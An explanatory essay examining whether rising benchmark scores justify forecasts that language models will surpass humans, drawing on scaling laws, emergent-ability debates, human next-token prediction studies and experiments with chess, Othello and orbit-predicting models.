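# Do rising benchmark scores show that language models will overtake humans?

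## The inference from higher scores to general superiority

Language models, the computer programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take in text and produce text. They score higher every year on tests of language, mathematics, programming and professional work, and many people conclude that they will surpass humans overall. For example, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that if the exponential progress of the past decade continues, AI will be "better than humans at essentially everything" within a few years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the passage, including his admission that continued progress "is not certain".

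He may turn out to be right even if the scores are not a good reason to think so. Judging whether they are requires some knowledge of how companies build the models and how the tests work.

### How developers build a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that developers set by training.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers collect an enormous body of text (websites, books, computer code) and cut it into short pieces, each a word or part of a word. The network takes in a stretch of text and gives every possible next piece a probability. The lower the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next, the larger the penalty. The average penalty is called the *loss*, and training adjusts the network's numbers a little at a time to reduce it. The network picks up what it has of the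 rules of grammar and the facts of chemistry through this process, without anyone writing them in.

A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may follow a question with five more, as an exam paper would, instead of answering it. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers to instructions. They also have people compare the model's own answers, and train it to produce the kind people prefer.

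Since about 2024, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, another kind of further training, has grown in importance. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times, a program checks whether the number matches or the code runs correctly, and training makes whatever led to the right results more likely. Developers don't need worked solutions for this, but they do need a way to check the results, and no program can do that for a great deal of human work.

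### How a benchmark works

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. For multiple-choice questions, the score is usually the percentage right. For programming tasks, a computer runs the model's code against tests that the model has not seen. Human experts may grade a report or a legal memo.

Researchers often add a human baseline, the score of a particular group of people on the same benchmark under stated conditions. Who those people were matters a good deal. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) discusses several well-known language benchmarks on which machines had passed the human baseline. The humans were typically workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, but headlines then announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading.

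The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts. One model can score quite differently in two harnesses. Once the best models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, the differences between their scores often come from chance and faulty questions. Researchers call this saturation and respond by writing a harder benchmark.

### The inference, step by step

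Written out, the inference runs like this:

1. Language models' scores on benchmarks are rising.
2. The scores measure an ability that reaches beyond the benchmark's own questions.
3. That ability is what general superiority consists of.
4. The rise will continue past the human level.
5. Therefore language models will overtake humans.

Step 1 is mostly true, but it fails when two scores on the curve are not comparable, for example because the newer model had a better harness or because its training text contained the test. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) points out that once someone has described a benchmark in public, it is likely to enter the training data of later models.

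Step 2 is false if the model reaches right answers by a method that works only on the test. For example, if the longest option in a multiple-choice exam is usually correct, a program could do well by picking the longest option. Mitchell calls such methods shortcuts and notes that many language benchmarks allowed them.

Step 3 can fail even when the ability is real. Most benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, which come with a stated goal, the necessary context and a way to check success. Much paid work is open-ended, meaning that people must first find or judge the goal, the context or the standard of success. A model could become superb at well-specified tasks and improve little at open-ended ones.

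Forecasters rely on step 4 when they extend a trend line. The step fails if whatever drives the rise (text, computing power, money, tasks with checkable answers) runs short before the models reach human level in the work that matters. Saturation also makes the step harder to test. Scores cannot go above 100 percent, so once models get full marks on a benchmark, it cannot measure further improvement.

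The conclusion follows if the first four steps hold. If one fails, the conclusion is unsupported but not refuted, because models might still overtake people by a method nobody has tried yet or through abilities that no benchmark measures.

In its weakest sense, "overtake" means scoring higher than a stated group of people on stated tasks. Doing a profession better requires more. A lawyer's week includes questions like those on a bar exam, but also a client who leaves out the important fact, a decision about whether to settle, and responsibility for the outcome a year later. General superiority requires still more, since it means doing better than humans across nearly all cognitive work, including open-ended work. It is easy to move without noticing from evidence of higher test scores, which is mostly what benchmarks supply, to a conclusion about general superiority.

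People who worry about catastrophic risk care most about general superiority, because a system that was better than humans across the board could out-plan its supervisors. They could then no longer count on correcting or stopping it. In his essay, as Axios describes it, Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that works autonomously and might produce biological agents and weapons systems. A system with narrower skills can also do serious harm, but people still have some abilities that it lacks.

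### What the tests test

Psychologists call the problem in step 2 one of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The problem predates computers. In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test" in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It*, which explained the new intelligence tests to general readers.

Boring meant his definition of intelligence, as what the tests test, to be a starting point. He called it narrow and regretted that psychologists had taken over a word whose everyday meaning is much broader. To go further, he proposed giving many people the test, measuring the same people at something else, and seeing how closely the two sets of results agree. Until someone has done that, a score shows only how well a person did on the test. He noted that the army had competent surgeons who rated low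 on its tests, and that nobody questioned their value.

Boring thought the tests did have something in common. People who do well on one tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a "common factor" that works through special abilities much as power works through a machine. This pattern is a large part of what makes exams useful, because someone who passes a hard one can usually do many things the examiners never asked about. But the pattern holds for people, who share a biology and much of their schooling. Language models acquire their abilities differently, so researchers would have to establish the pattern separately for models before relying on it.

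Even in people, the correlation between scores on different tests does not prove that intelligence is a single quantity. An essay in Notes from the Circus describes a 2006 model by the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues in which separate abilities help one another develop, so the scores become correlated without a common quantity causing it. The essay disputes a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. That formula requires a scale on which equal steps are equal amounts, and the essay argues that nobody has shown that intelligence has one.

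Critics of AI benchmarks disagree about what to do instead. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without producing any general capacity to reason. On this view, a good test has to examine how the system arrives at its answers. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would rather drop the notion of intelligence. They argue that tests built around it fail to predict performance on practical tasks such as summarising and coding, and that evaluators should measure breadth and reliability across many tasks.

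The practical view of overtaking has much in its favor, since a system that did nearly all cognitive work better than people would have overtaken them, however it worked. Chollet's point still matters, but for a different reason. Nobody can test every task in advance, and how a system gets its answers is a clue to how it will do on untested ones.

### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The oldest objection to the inference comes from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965), who reviewed the first decade of AI research in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He began with a 1957 forecast by Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders. Simon expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, and expected machines to handle, in a "visible future", as wide a range of problems as people had applied their minds to.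 Dreyfus found instead that researchers repeatedly had quick success on simple tasks, followed by diminishing returns. The chess program that Simon wrote with two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves.

The researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by that definition, the first person to climb a tree had already made "tangible progress" towards a flight to the moon. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) credited the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with naming this mistake the first-step fallacy.

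Bar-Hillel had seen early progress mislead researchers in machine translation. They made rapid gains in the first year and thought a working system was close. They had solved many problems, but those were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard, so the early pace was no guide to later progress. Dreyfus argued that the successes came in activities with explicit rules and meanings that do not depend on context, such as simple games and proofs in logic. Researchers then expected the same success in activities where a person must first work out what is relevant. This distinction is nearly the same as the one between well-specified tasks and open-ended work, so his objection applies to step 3 as much as to step 4.

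*Will scaling work* includes a modern version of the objection, which is that language models reason poorly even after training on as much data as a person would see in 20,000 years, so adding far more data might not be enough either. It compares this to the fact that no amount of jet fuel will get an airplane to the moon.

Still, digital computers have since achieved several feats that Dreyfus treated as distant or impossible for them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. Dreyfus made fun of the all-purpose print-reading machine that was always a few years away, but an ordinary phone can now read print. His table of intelligent activities listed natural-language translation among those for which no kind of program existed, and language models now translate for many people every day.

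A defender of Dreyfus can answer that the advances in reading and translation came from neural networks, not from the hand-written rules he was attacking. Dreyfus himself said that people did eventually get gold from lead, but not by alchemy. The defence works less well for chess, where progress came mostly from faster search, the approach he thought had stalled. He also expected real progress to need "computers of an entirely different sort", but today's neural networks run on digital computers.

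So neither the tree analogy nor the height reached so far can tell us whether a particular climb is hopeless. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, in 1926, rose about 12 metres, which is lower than many trees, but the rockets that took people to the moon worked on the same principle. Someone comparing only the heights would have thought the tree more promising. The rocket differed in its means of ascent, which engineers could keep scaling up. Interpreting a rising benchmark score also requires looking at what is causing the rise, which can differ from one benchmark to the next.

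### Why human difficulty is a poor guide

Tasks may not form a single scale from easy to hard, so a model that solves problems beyond most mathematicians can't necessarily do an office clerk's job. The main reason for doubting that such a scale exists is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in 1988 that it is comparatively easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. His explanation, which Mitchell quotes, is that seeing and moving feel effortless because they rest on a billion years of evolution, while deliberate reasoning is a thin and recent layer on top.

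Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, compares multiplying ten-digit numbers, which people struggle to do in their heads, with drawing a box around each cat in a photograph, which they do easily. Computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but did not match people at drawing the boxes until the 2010s.

AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* objects that nobody has tested the paradox empirically, that it really describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on, and that it cannot predict what will be easy or hard for machines. This is a fair objection to the strong reading of the paradox, that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. The case against ranking humans and models on a single scale needs only Erdil's weaker claim that difficulty for humans is at best weakly correlated with difficulty for AI. If that claim is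 right, an employer learns much less about a model that passes an exam few people can pass than about a job applicant who passes it.

The evidence therefore has to be assessed one benchmark at a time, with the same questions for each. What did the benchmark measure, and which people were the models compared with? What training raised the score, and could the same training improve work whose answers no program can check? What happened when someone had to use the model's output outside the test?

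## Predicting the next word

Language models surpassed people years ago at predicting the next piece of a text, which is what developers train them to do in pretraining. Few people outside the field noticed. This task makes a good first case because the training and the test are the same.

### What the loss measures

Researchers call the pieces of text *tokens*. The penalty for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it beforehand. Suppose a model takes in "The cat sat on the" and gives "mat" a probability of 1/2. If "mat" comes next, the penalty is about 0.69. At a probability of 1/4 it would be about 1.39, and at 1/100 about 4.61. The penalty is zero only if the probability was 1.

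The average of these penalties is the loss, or *cross-entropy loss* in full. For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/100, it is (0.69 + 1.39 + 4.61) / 3, or 2.23. Many papers instead report *perplexity*, which is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss. Here the perplexity is 9.3, the same as for a model that spread its probability evenly over about nine candidates each time.

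The penalty grows without limit as the probability the model gave to the actual next token approaches zero, so a model does badly if it puts nearly all its probability on one token and is sometimes wrong. To keep the loss low, a model has to give a sensible probability to every token that might come next.

### How the loss falls

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and looked for a formula that would fit their losses. They settled on this one:

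L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments.

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. For example, nobody can tell from "My sister's name is" which name will follow. A/N^α is the additional loss from using a network of limited size, and it shrinks as the network grows. B/D^β is the additional loss from training on a limited amount of text, and it shrinks as the amount of text grows.

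The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. To test their findings, the team built a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Ten times the parameters and ten times the text give 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. The computation needed is roughly proportional to N times D, so this improvement requires about a hundred times as much computation and reduces the perplexity from about 6.9 to about 6.1.

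The published constants turned out to be slightly off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by reading the colours of the dots in a published chart, then fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's team confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the published constants worse. The new constants give about 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the model ten times larger in both respects. They also raise E from 1.69 to 1.82, so the original formula's prediction for the larger model is about the same as the new formula's floor for a model of any size. The curve kept its general shape, but the two fits give different estimates of how much room for improvement is left, which is what a forecaster would most like to know. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still gives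 the original constants.

The formula also has no term for arithmetic, law or any other skill. Suppose one token in every thousand is the answer to a sum, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1 percent to 99 percent. The model has learned to add, but its loss has fallen by only about 0.005, and slightly better predictions of commas could have lowered it by the same amount.

A small difference in loss can accompany large differences in other abilities, and the loss alone doesn't show which ones. Chinchilla used about the same computing power as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and much less training text. Chinchilla's loss on one collection of web pages was only about 3.5 percent lower, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, was more than seven percentage points higher.

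### People against models

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) measured how well people do this task by asking 60 of them to play it as a game. The players were staff and advisers of the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. They guessed the most likely next token in random passages from the web and saw the correct token after each guess.

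The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time on average. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, scored 56 percent on the same data. A model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, did better than every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent.

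Tokens are an awkward unit for people, who don't usually think in fragments of words. When the researchers kept only the tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of this came from removing fragments and how much from removing rare names, which models predict unusually well.

Models are trained to assign probabilities to all possible next tokens rather than make a single best guess, so a second experiment estimated human perplexity. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. Instead, 54 people saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, the real one and a suggestion from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. They rated how likely a candidate was to be the real token by choosing one of 11 probabilities between 1 and 99 percent. The researchers used these answers to estimate how much probability people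 would have given the real token.

People did worse than GPT-2 small here too. This result is less secure because it rests on only 120 passages and some players found the scoring hard to understand. The method also penalises people who are bad at stating probabilities, even if they have a good sense of what comes next. The guessing game doesn't have that weakness, and Shlegeris and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with a similar outcome. In that comparison, 50 people together predicted 28 percent of the words in a podcast, and GPT-2 predicted 36 percent.

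GPT-2 still wrote worse than the people it beat at predicting the next word. Writing a coherent sentence requires only one reasonable continuation, while predicting well requires the right probabilities for all of them. Much of what this takes, such as knowing the name of a minor footballer or the standard wording under a newspaper photograph, has little to do with writing well. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models' broader general knowledge may explain part of their win, and that a model can be an excellent predictor and still plan badly.

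In this case, the score passed the human level and kept rising, but the models didn't become generally superior to people. Step 3 of the inference failed, because being better than people at guessing tokens is not the same as being better at most of what people do. The human score also wasn't a special point in the models' progress. Developers kept reducing the loss, and later models wrote far better than GPT-2.

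### Whether human text sets a ceiling

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can require more ability than writing it. He was replying to the claim that a model trained on human writing can at best imitate the people who wrote it.

One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves, such as "8633, 89, 97". The writer could choose 89 and 97 and then multiply them. A model that predicts the line from left to right gets 8633 first, so it has to find the factors to give 89 a high probability. If the primes have hundreds of digits, a computer can still multiply them in a moment, but nobody knows a practical way to find them from their product on an ordinary computer.

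More common kinds of text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist writes down what happened in an experiment, but someone predicting the results section has to work it out from the description of the method. A journalist can report an event that no one could have foreseen. A writer may spend days on a page that the model has to predict as it goes along. Even human mistakes can be hard to predict, because the predictor has to know which mistake a particular person would make.

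Yudkowsky is right that a model could predict text as well as the best human and still reduce its loss by predicting better. This refutes the argument that training on human text must limit a model to human ability.

He also called it "naked mathematical truth" that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Several people who commented on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted the broader conclusion but objected to this comparison. A perfect predictor would reach the lowest possible loss, but that doesn't tell us what loss a network of limited size will reach. Which task is harder depends on how well the model must predict. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is harder than functioning as a typical human, but Chinchilla could reach a loss of about 1.94 and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs.

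Another reply was that practically every task can be done better than humans do it, including chess and calculating the digits of pi. The important question is whether training gets a model far above the human level, and at which parts of the task. Lists of large primes make up a tiny share of web text, so learning to factor large numbers would hardly change the average loss. Training can usually reduce the loss more easily in other ways.

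The scaling formula doesn't establish how much prediction could improve either. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the part of the loss that no predictor could remove, but they estimated it from models with at most about 16 billion parameters. If none of those models had begun to pick up some difficult pattern, the estimate of E could include loss that a better predictor would remove.

A model may also be capable of more than its output suggests. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress playing someone who makes mistakes. She has to anticipate the mistakes, but making them on stage doesn't mean she is equally prone to them. Similarly, a pretrained model will probably continue a weak student essay with more weak writing, because that is what usually follows. Its output would look the same whether or not it could write a better essay.

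Average-looking text is therefore poor evidence that a model has only average ability, but it isn't evidence of greater ability either. To find out, researchers have to get the model to do something other than imitate. Some systems have beaten the players whose games they learned from, so it is possible to surpass the people who produced the training data, at least in games. Developers also no longer rely on prediction alone. A 2024 review under Yudkowsky's post called the question about purely predictive models academic because companies were already adding artificial training data and human feedback.

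### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

More training gradually reduces a language model's average error in predicting the next word, but it might also turn the model into a different kind of system. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected results that seemed to show this. They called an ability *emergent* if small models lack it and large models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small models' scores.

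One example was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, on which small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero. Scores stayed there while the training computation grew by several orders of magnitude, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, but models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

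The most interesting example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on the standard version. Its developers suggested that the network's design or the next-token objective might be responsible, and proposed a different kind of model. Google then trained PaLM, a larger model with 540 billion parameters and essentially the same design, and it did better than guessing. Scaling up the same kind of model was enough, though GPT-3's developers had doubted it would be.

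Wei and colleagues cautioned that there was "no guarantee that scaling enables an ability to reach the desired level," and dozens of tasks remained at chance level even for the largest models. Factors other than size also affected performance. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 and another large model were near chance, a version of PaLM with less than half as many parameters as either did better, possibly because of better training data.

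Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and gets a point only if all five digits are correct. If it gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others, its chance of a point is that probability raised to the fifth power.

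| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right | Average number of correct digits |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 4.0 |
| 95% | 77% | 4.75 |
| 99% | 95% | 4.95 |

The last column rises steadily with the first, but the middle column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same contrast in real results when they replaced exact accuracy with *token edit distance*, the number of single-token changes needed to correct an answer. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) reproduces their curves for adding two four-digit numbers, which change abruptly under exact accuracy and much more gradually under token edit distance.

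Small tests make the effect stronger. A model that gets 0.03 percent of answers right will usually score zero on a test with 200 questions, so it seems to have no ability. The Decoder quotes the researchers as saying that the effect is partly due to a shortage of test data and the small number of large models compared. To test their explanation, they also looked at large image models, for which no one had claimed emergent abilities. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that a jump appeared when Schaeffer applied a similarly harsh measure to one of these models.

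This is good evidence that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the model. The rise still matters, because an accountant has little use for a total with four correct digits out of five, and a model that goes from 3 percent to 77 percent has become useful for work it couldn't do before. But if the model improves gradually, evaluators who measure partial success may see the rise coming. This is difficult in practice. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that on six tasks the loss improved while accuracy stayed flat, but they couldn't use this to predict when accuracy would rise.

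The scoring explanation also doesn't cover every case. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so there is no string of digits to get right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by the probability they gave to the correct option, which can rise by any small amount. Even so, performance began to improve only once pretraining loss fell below a threshold.

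A jump in a score doesn't prove that a new mechanism has formed in the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that averaging easy and hard questions together can also create an apparent jump. It recommends checking whether the jump survives a change of measure, questions and prompting method, and then looking for a mechanism that small models don't have. Researchers have found such mechanisms, including the *induction head*, a part of the network that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures and interprets them as a sign of real reorganisation.

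More of the same training can therefore change how a model works as well as how often it is right. But the known examples are specific mechanisms, such as copying a pattern or doing a certain kind of arithmetic. Anyone who expects models to surpass humans generally in this way needs a further reason to think the next mechanism will be the one that open-ended work requires.

### Forecasting task scores from the loss

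If scores on useful tasks followed the loss closely, forecasters could predict them by extending the loss curve. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) still described the loss as strongly predictable but specific abilities as hard to predict. More recent research has clarified how the two are related, but the relationship remains complicated.

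Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier project and found that scores improved in a regular way as the loss fell on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the other 28, the scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped, rose and fell, or worsened as the loss fell.

The details of an experiment could also change the result. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one project's scores followed a clean curve and another's didn't, although the projects shared several collections of training text. Their experiments differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Researchers also have to choose a text for measuring the loss, and a different choice could change which training data looked better.

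These results come from only two projects, and the models in one of them had at most a billion parameters, tiny by today's standards. Lourie and colleagues say that better methods might remove some of the irregularity. Other researchers have found much more regular results by holding more things constant. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a 2025 finding that the loss does correspond to ability, even across models of different sizes and designs, as long as they were all trained on the same pretraining data.

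The two findings are consistent because a loss is an average over a particular text. A model that learned mostly from computer code and one that learned mostly from novels could reach the same average by being good at different things. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites evidence that models with nearly identical losses can differ substantially on tasks. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore uses a model's losses on individual tokens, instead of relying on the average, along with its earlier task scores to predict its later ones.

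These methods are most useful to a developer planning a larger version of a model it already has. They are less useful for comparing companies, which train on different data and usually keep it secret. Later training also makes scores harder to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that under controlled conditions accuracy often follows a simple curve as training computation grows, but that training a model to follow instructions or satisfy human preferences can shift its scores substantially with no change in pretraining. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can shift mathematics scores in the same way, so two models with the same N, D and pretraining loss can end up with very different scores.

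## Chess games and planetary orbits

Language models learn from text on so many subjects that researchers can rarely say exactly what a model learned when its loss fell. Some researchers therefore train small models on one kind of data with known rules, such as chess games or planetary orbits. They can then check what the models learned against those rules.

### Learning from weak chess players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Transcendence* whether a model that only imitates chess players can become better than all of them. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess website. Each game was a line of text listing the moves and the result, and the models learned to predict what came next. The models never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

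Each model learned only from games by players rated up to a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength. The models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. This is a large gain for the model with the lower cap, because a player rated 450 points above an opponent can expect to take roughly 93 percent of the points. The model capped at 1500 didn't exceed its cap.

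The two successful models did this well only at a low *sampling temperature*, a setting that controls how the software picks a move from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the software picks each move as often as the probabilities indicate. At any other temperature T, it usually raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If three moves have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, for example, then at a temperature of 0.1 the software picks the likeliest move more than 99 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues got their best ratings at 0.001, where it almost always picks the likeliest move.

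This helps because a perfectly trained imitator's probabilities are an average of its players' probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it plays as if it chose one of the players at random before each move. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a model can't do better than its best player if all the players contribute equally in every position. At a very low temperature, the model plays the most popular move, as if the players had voted.

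If each player finds the best move 60 percent of the time and errs independently of the others, a majority in a group of 11 will find it about 75 percent of the time, and a majority in a group of 101 about 98 percent. In chess, the best move only needs more votes than any other move, so it can win even when most players are wrong, if they make different mistakes.

The details of the games fit this explanation. Zhang and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate the winning chances of the model capped at 1000 after each of its moves. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the average from 37.8 to about 40 percent, and much of the gain came from a few positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and the vote removes many of these blunders. The model still played the move Stockfish rated best only 30 percent of the time, up from 23 percent.

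Most positions in the middle of a game occur only once in the data, so the model can't have literally counted votes. It had to estimate what its players would do in positions that none of them had faced, so it must have learned something that carries over from one position to another.

Voting can't remove an error that most of the players share, because the error is then the most popular move. Nor can it find a strong move that none of them would consider. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert's reach. They suggest that the model with a cap of 1500 failed because its players' mistakes were less varied. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They did find that players' choices in common positions became less varied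 as the cap rose, though three models are too few to settle the matter.

### Learning from its own games

AlphaZero, by contrast, surpassed human players without using human games. It began with the rules and random play. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent, introduced the program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

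AlphaZero's neural network gives each possible move a probability and estimates who will win. A search procedure uses these numbers to look ahead, and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. The program plays against itself in this way, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search selected and the result of each game. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

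This process makes a move more likely if it leads to wins and less likely if it leads to losses, even when every human expert would judge the move differently. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes how AlphaZero used the same design to become stronger than the other leading programs in chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions per second, while the rival program Stockfish examined 70 million, so it didn't win by searching faster.

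AlphaZero and the Lichess models differ in too many ways for a controlled comparison. AlphaZero looked ahead during play and used far more computing power, so its different objective can't fully explain its stronger play. But the objective does explain why AlphaZero wasn't limited to human skill, because it was trained to win rather than to match human moves.

This method requires complete rules and a clear result so that a program can play and score millions of games without human help. Language models can train in a similar way in mathematics and programming, using reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but open-ended work rarely has such rules or results.

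### A board inside the model

The chess ratings don't show what the Lichess models computed when they chose a move. Kenneth Li and colleagues investigated this question with a simpler game, Othello, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Two players take turns placing tiles on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a line of the opponent's tiles turns them over. A move is legal only if it turns over at least one tile, so whether it is legal depends on the colours of the tiles already on the board.

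Li's team trained a model, Othello-GPT, to extend lists of Othello moves with legal ones. The lists named the squares where players placed tiles, but not the colours on the board after each move. The model learned to produce legal moves with high accuracy. It could have done this by learning associations between moves, such as which squares often follow others, or by keeping track of the board.

As a model processes a game, its layers produce long lists of numbers called *activations*. The researchers trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict from these numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. The probe succeeded, so the activations contained information about the board. But the model might not have used this information, and a powerful enough probe might itself have computed part of the board.

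The team therefore changed the model's activations until the probe's output showed a different board, for example with one tile in the other colour, and then let the model continue. Its predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on the altered board, even though it had received the same list of moves. This means the model was using its record of the board to predict moves.

Li's team had found that simple linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, did worse than more complicated ones. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model recorded whether a tile belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. Linear probes worked well once the researchers looked for that, and the researchers could control the model's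 moves by adding simple patterns of numbers to its activations. This makes it less likely that the earlier probes had worked out the board themselves instead of reading it from the model's activations.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models of various designs on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. *MetaOthello* (2026) notes that researchers have found similar board tracking in models that play chess. It defines a *world model* as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of whatever produced the data. By that definition, Othello-GPT acquired a world model of Othello just by learning to predict moves.

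### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. His laws predicted their positions very well but didn't explain why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived Kepler's laws from a law of gravitation, which also applies to falling objects and tides. It states that the force between two bodies is

F = G m₁m₂/r²

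where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained to predict orbits learns Newtonian mechanics. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

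They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on a small amount of new data, to predict the force on a planet. The data contained the true force at 1 percent of the positions in our own solar system. A model that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples, but this model's predictions for the remaining positions were poor.

In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law the model's answers followed. Searches on five samples produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When a simple comparison program received the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law all five times.

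This comparison favored the simple program because the model received no masses. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star, so nobody could infer it from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two true force values from every test system in the training data. Within one system, the masses stay the same and only the distance changes. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, but its answers led to another wrong formula.

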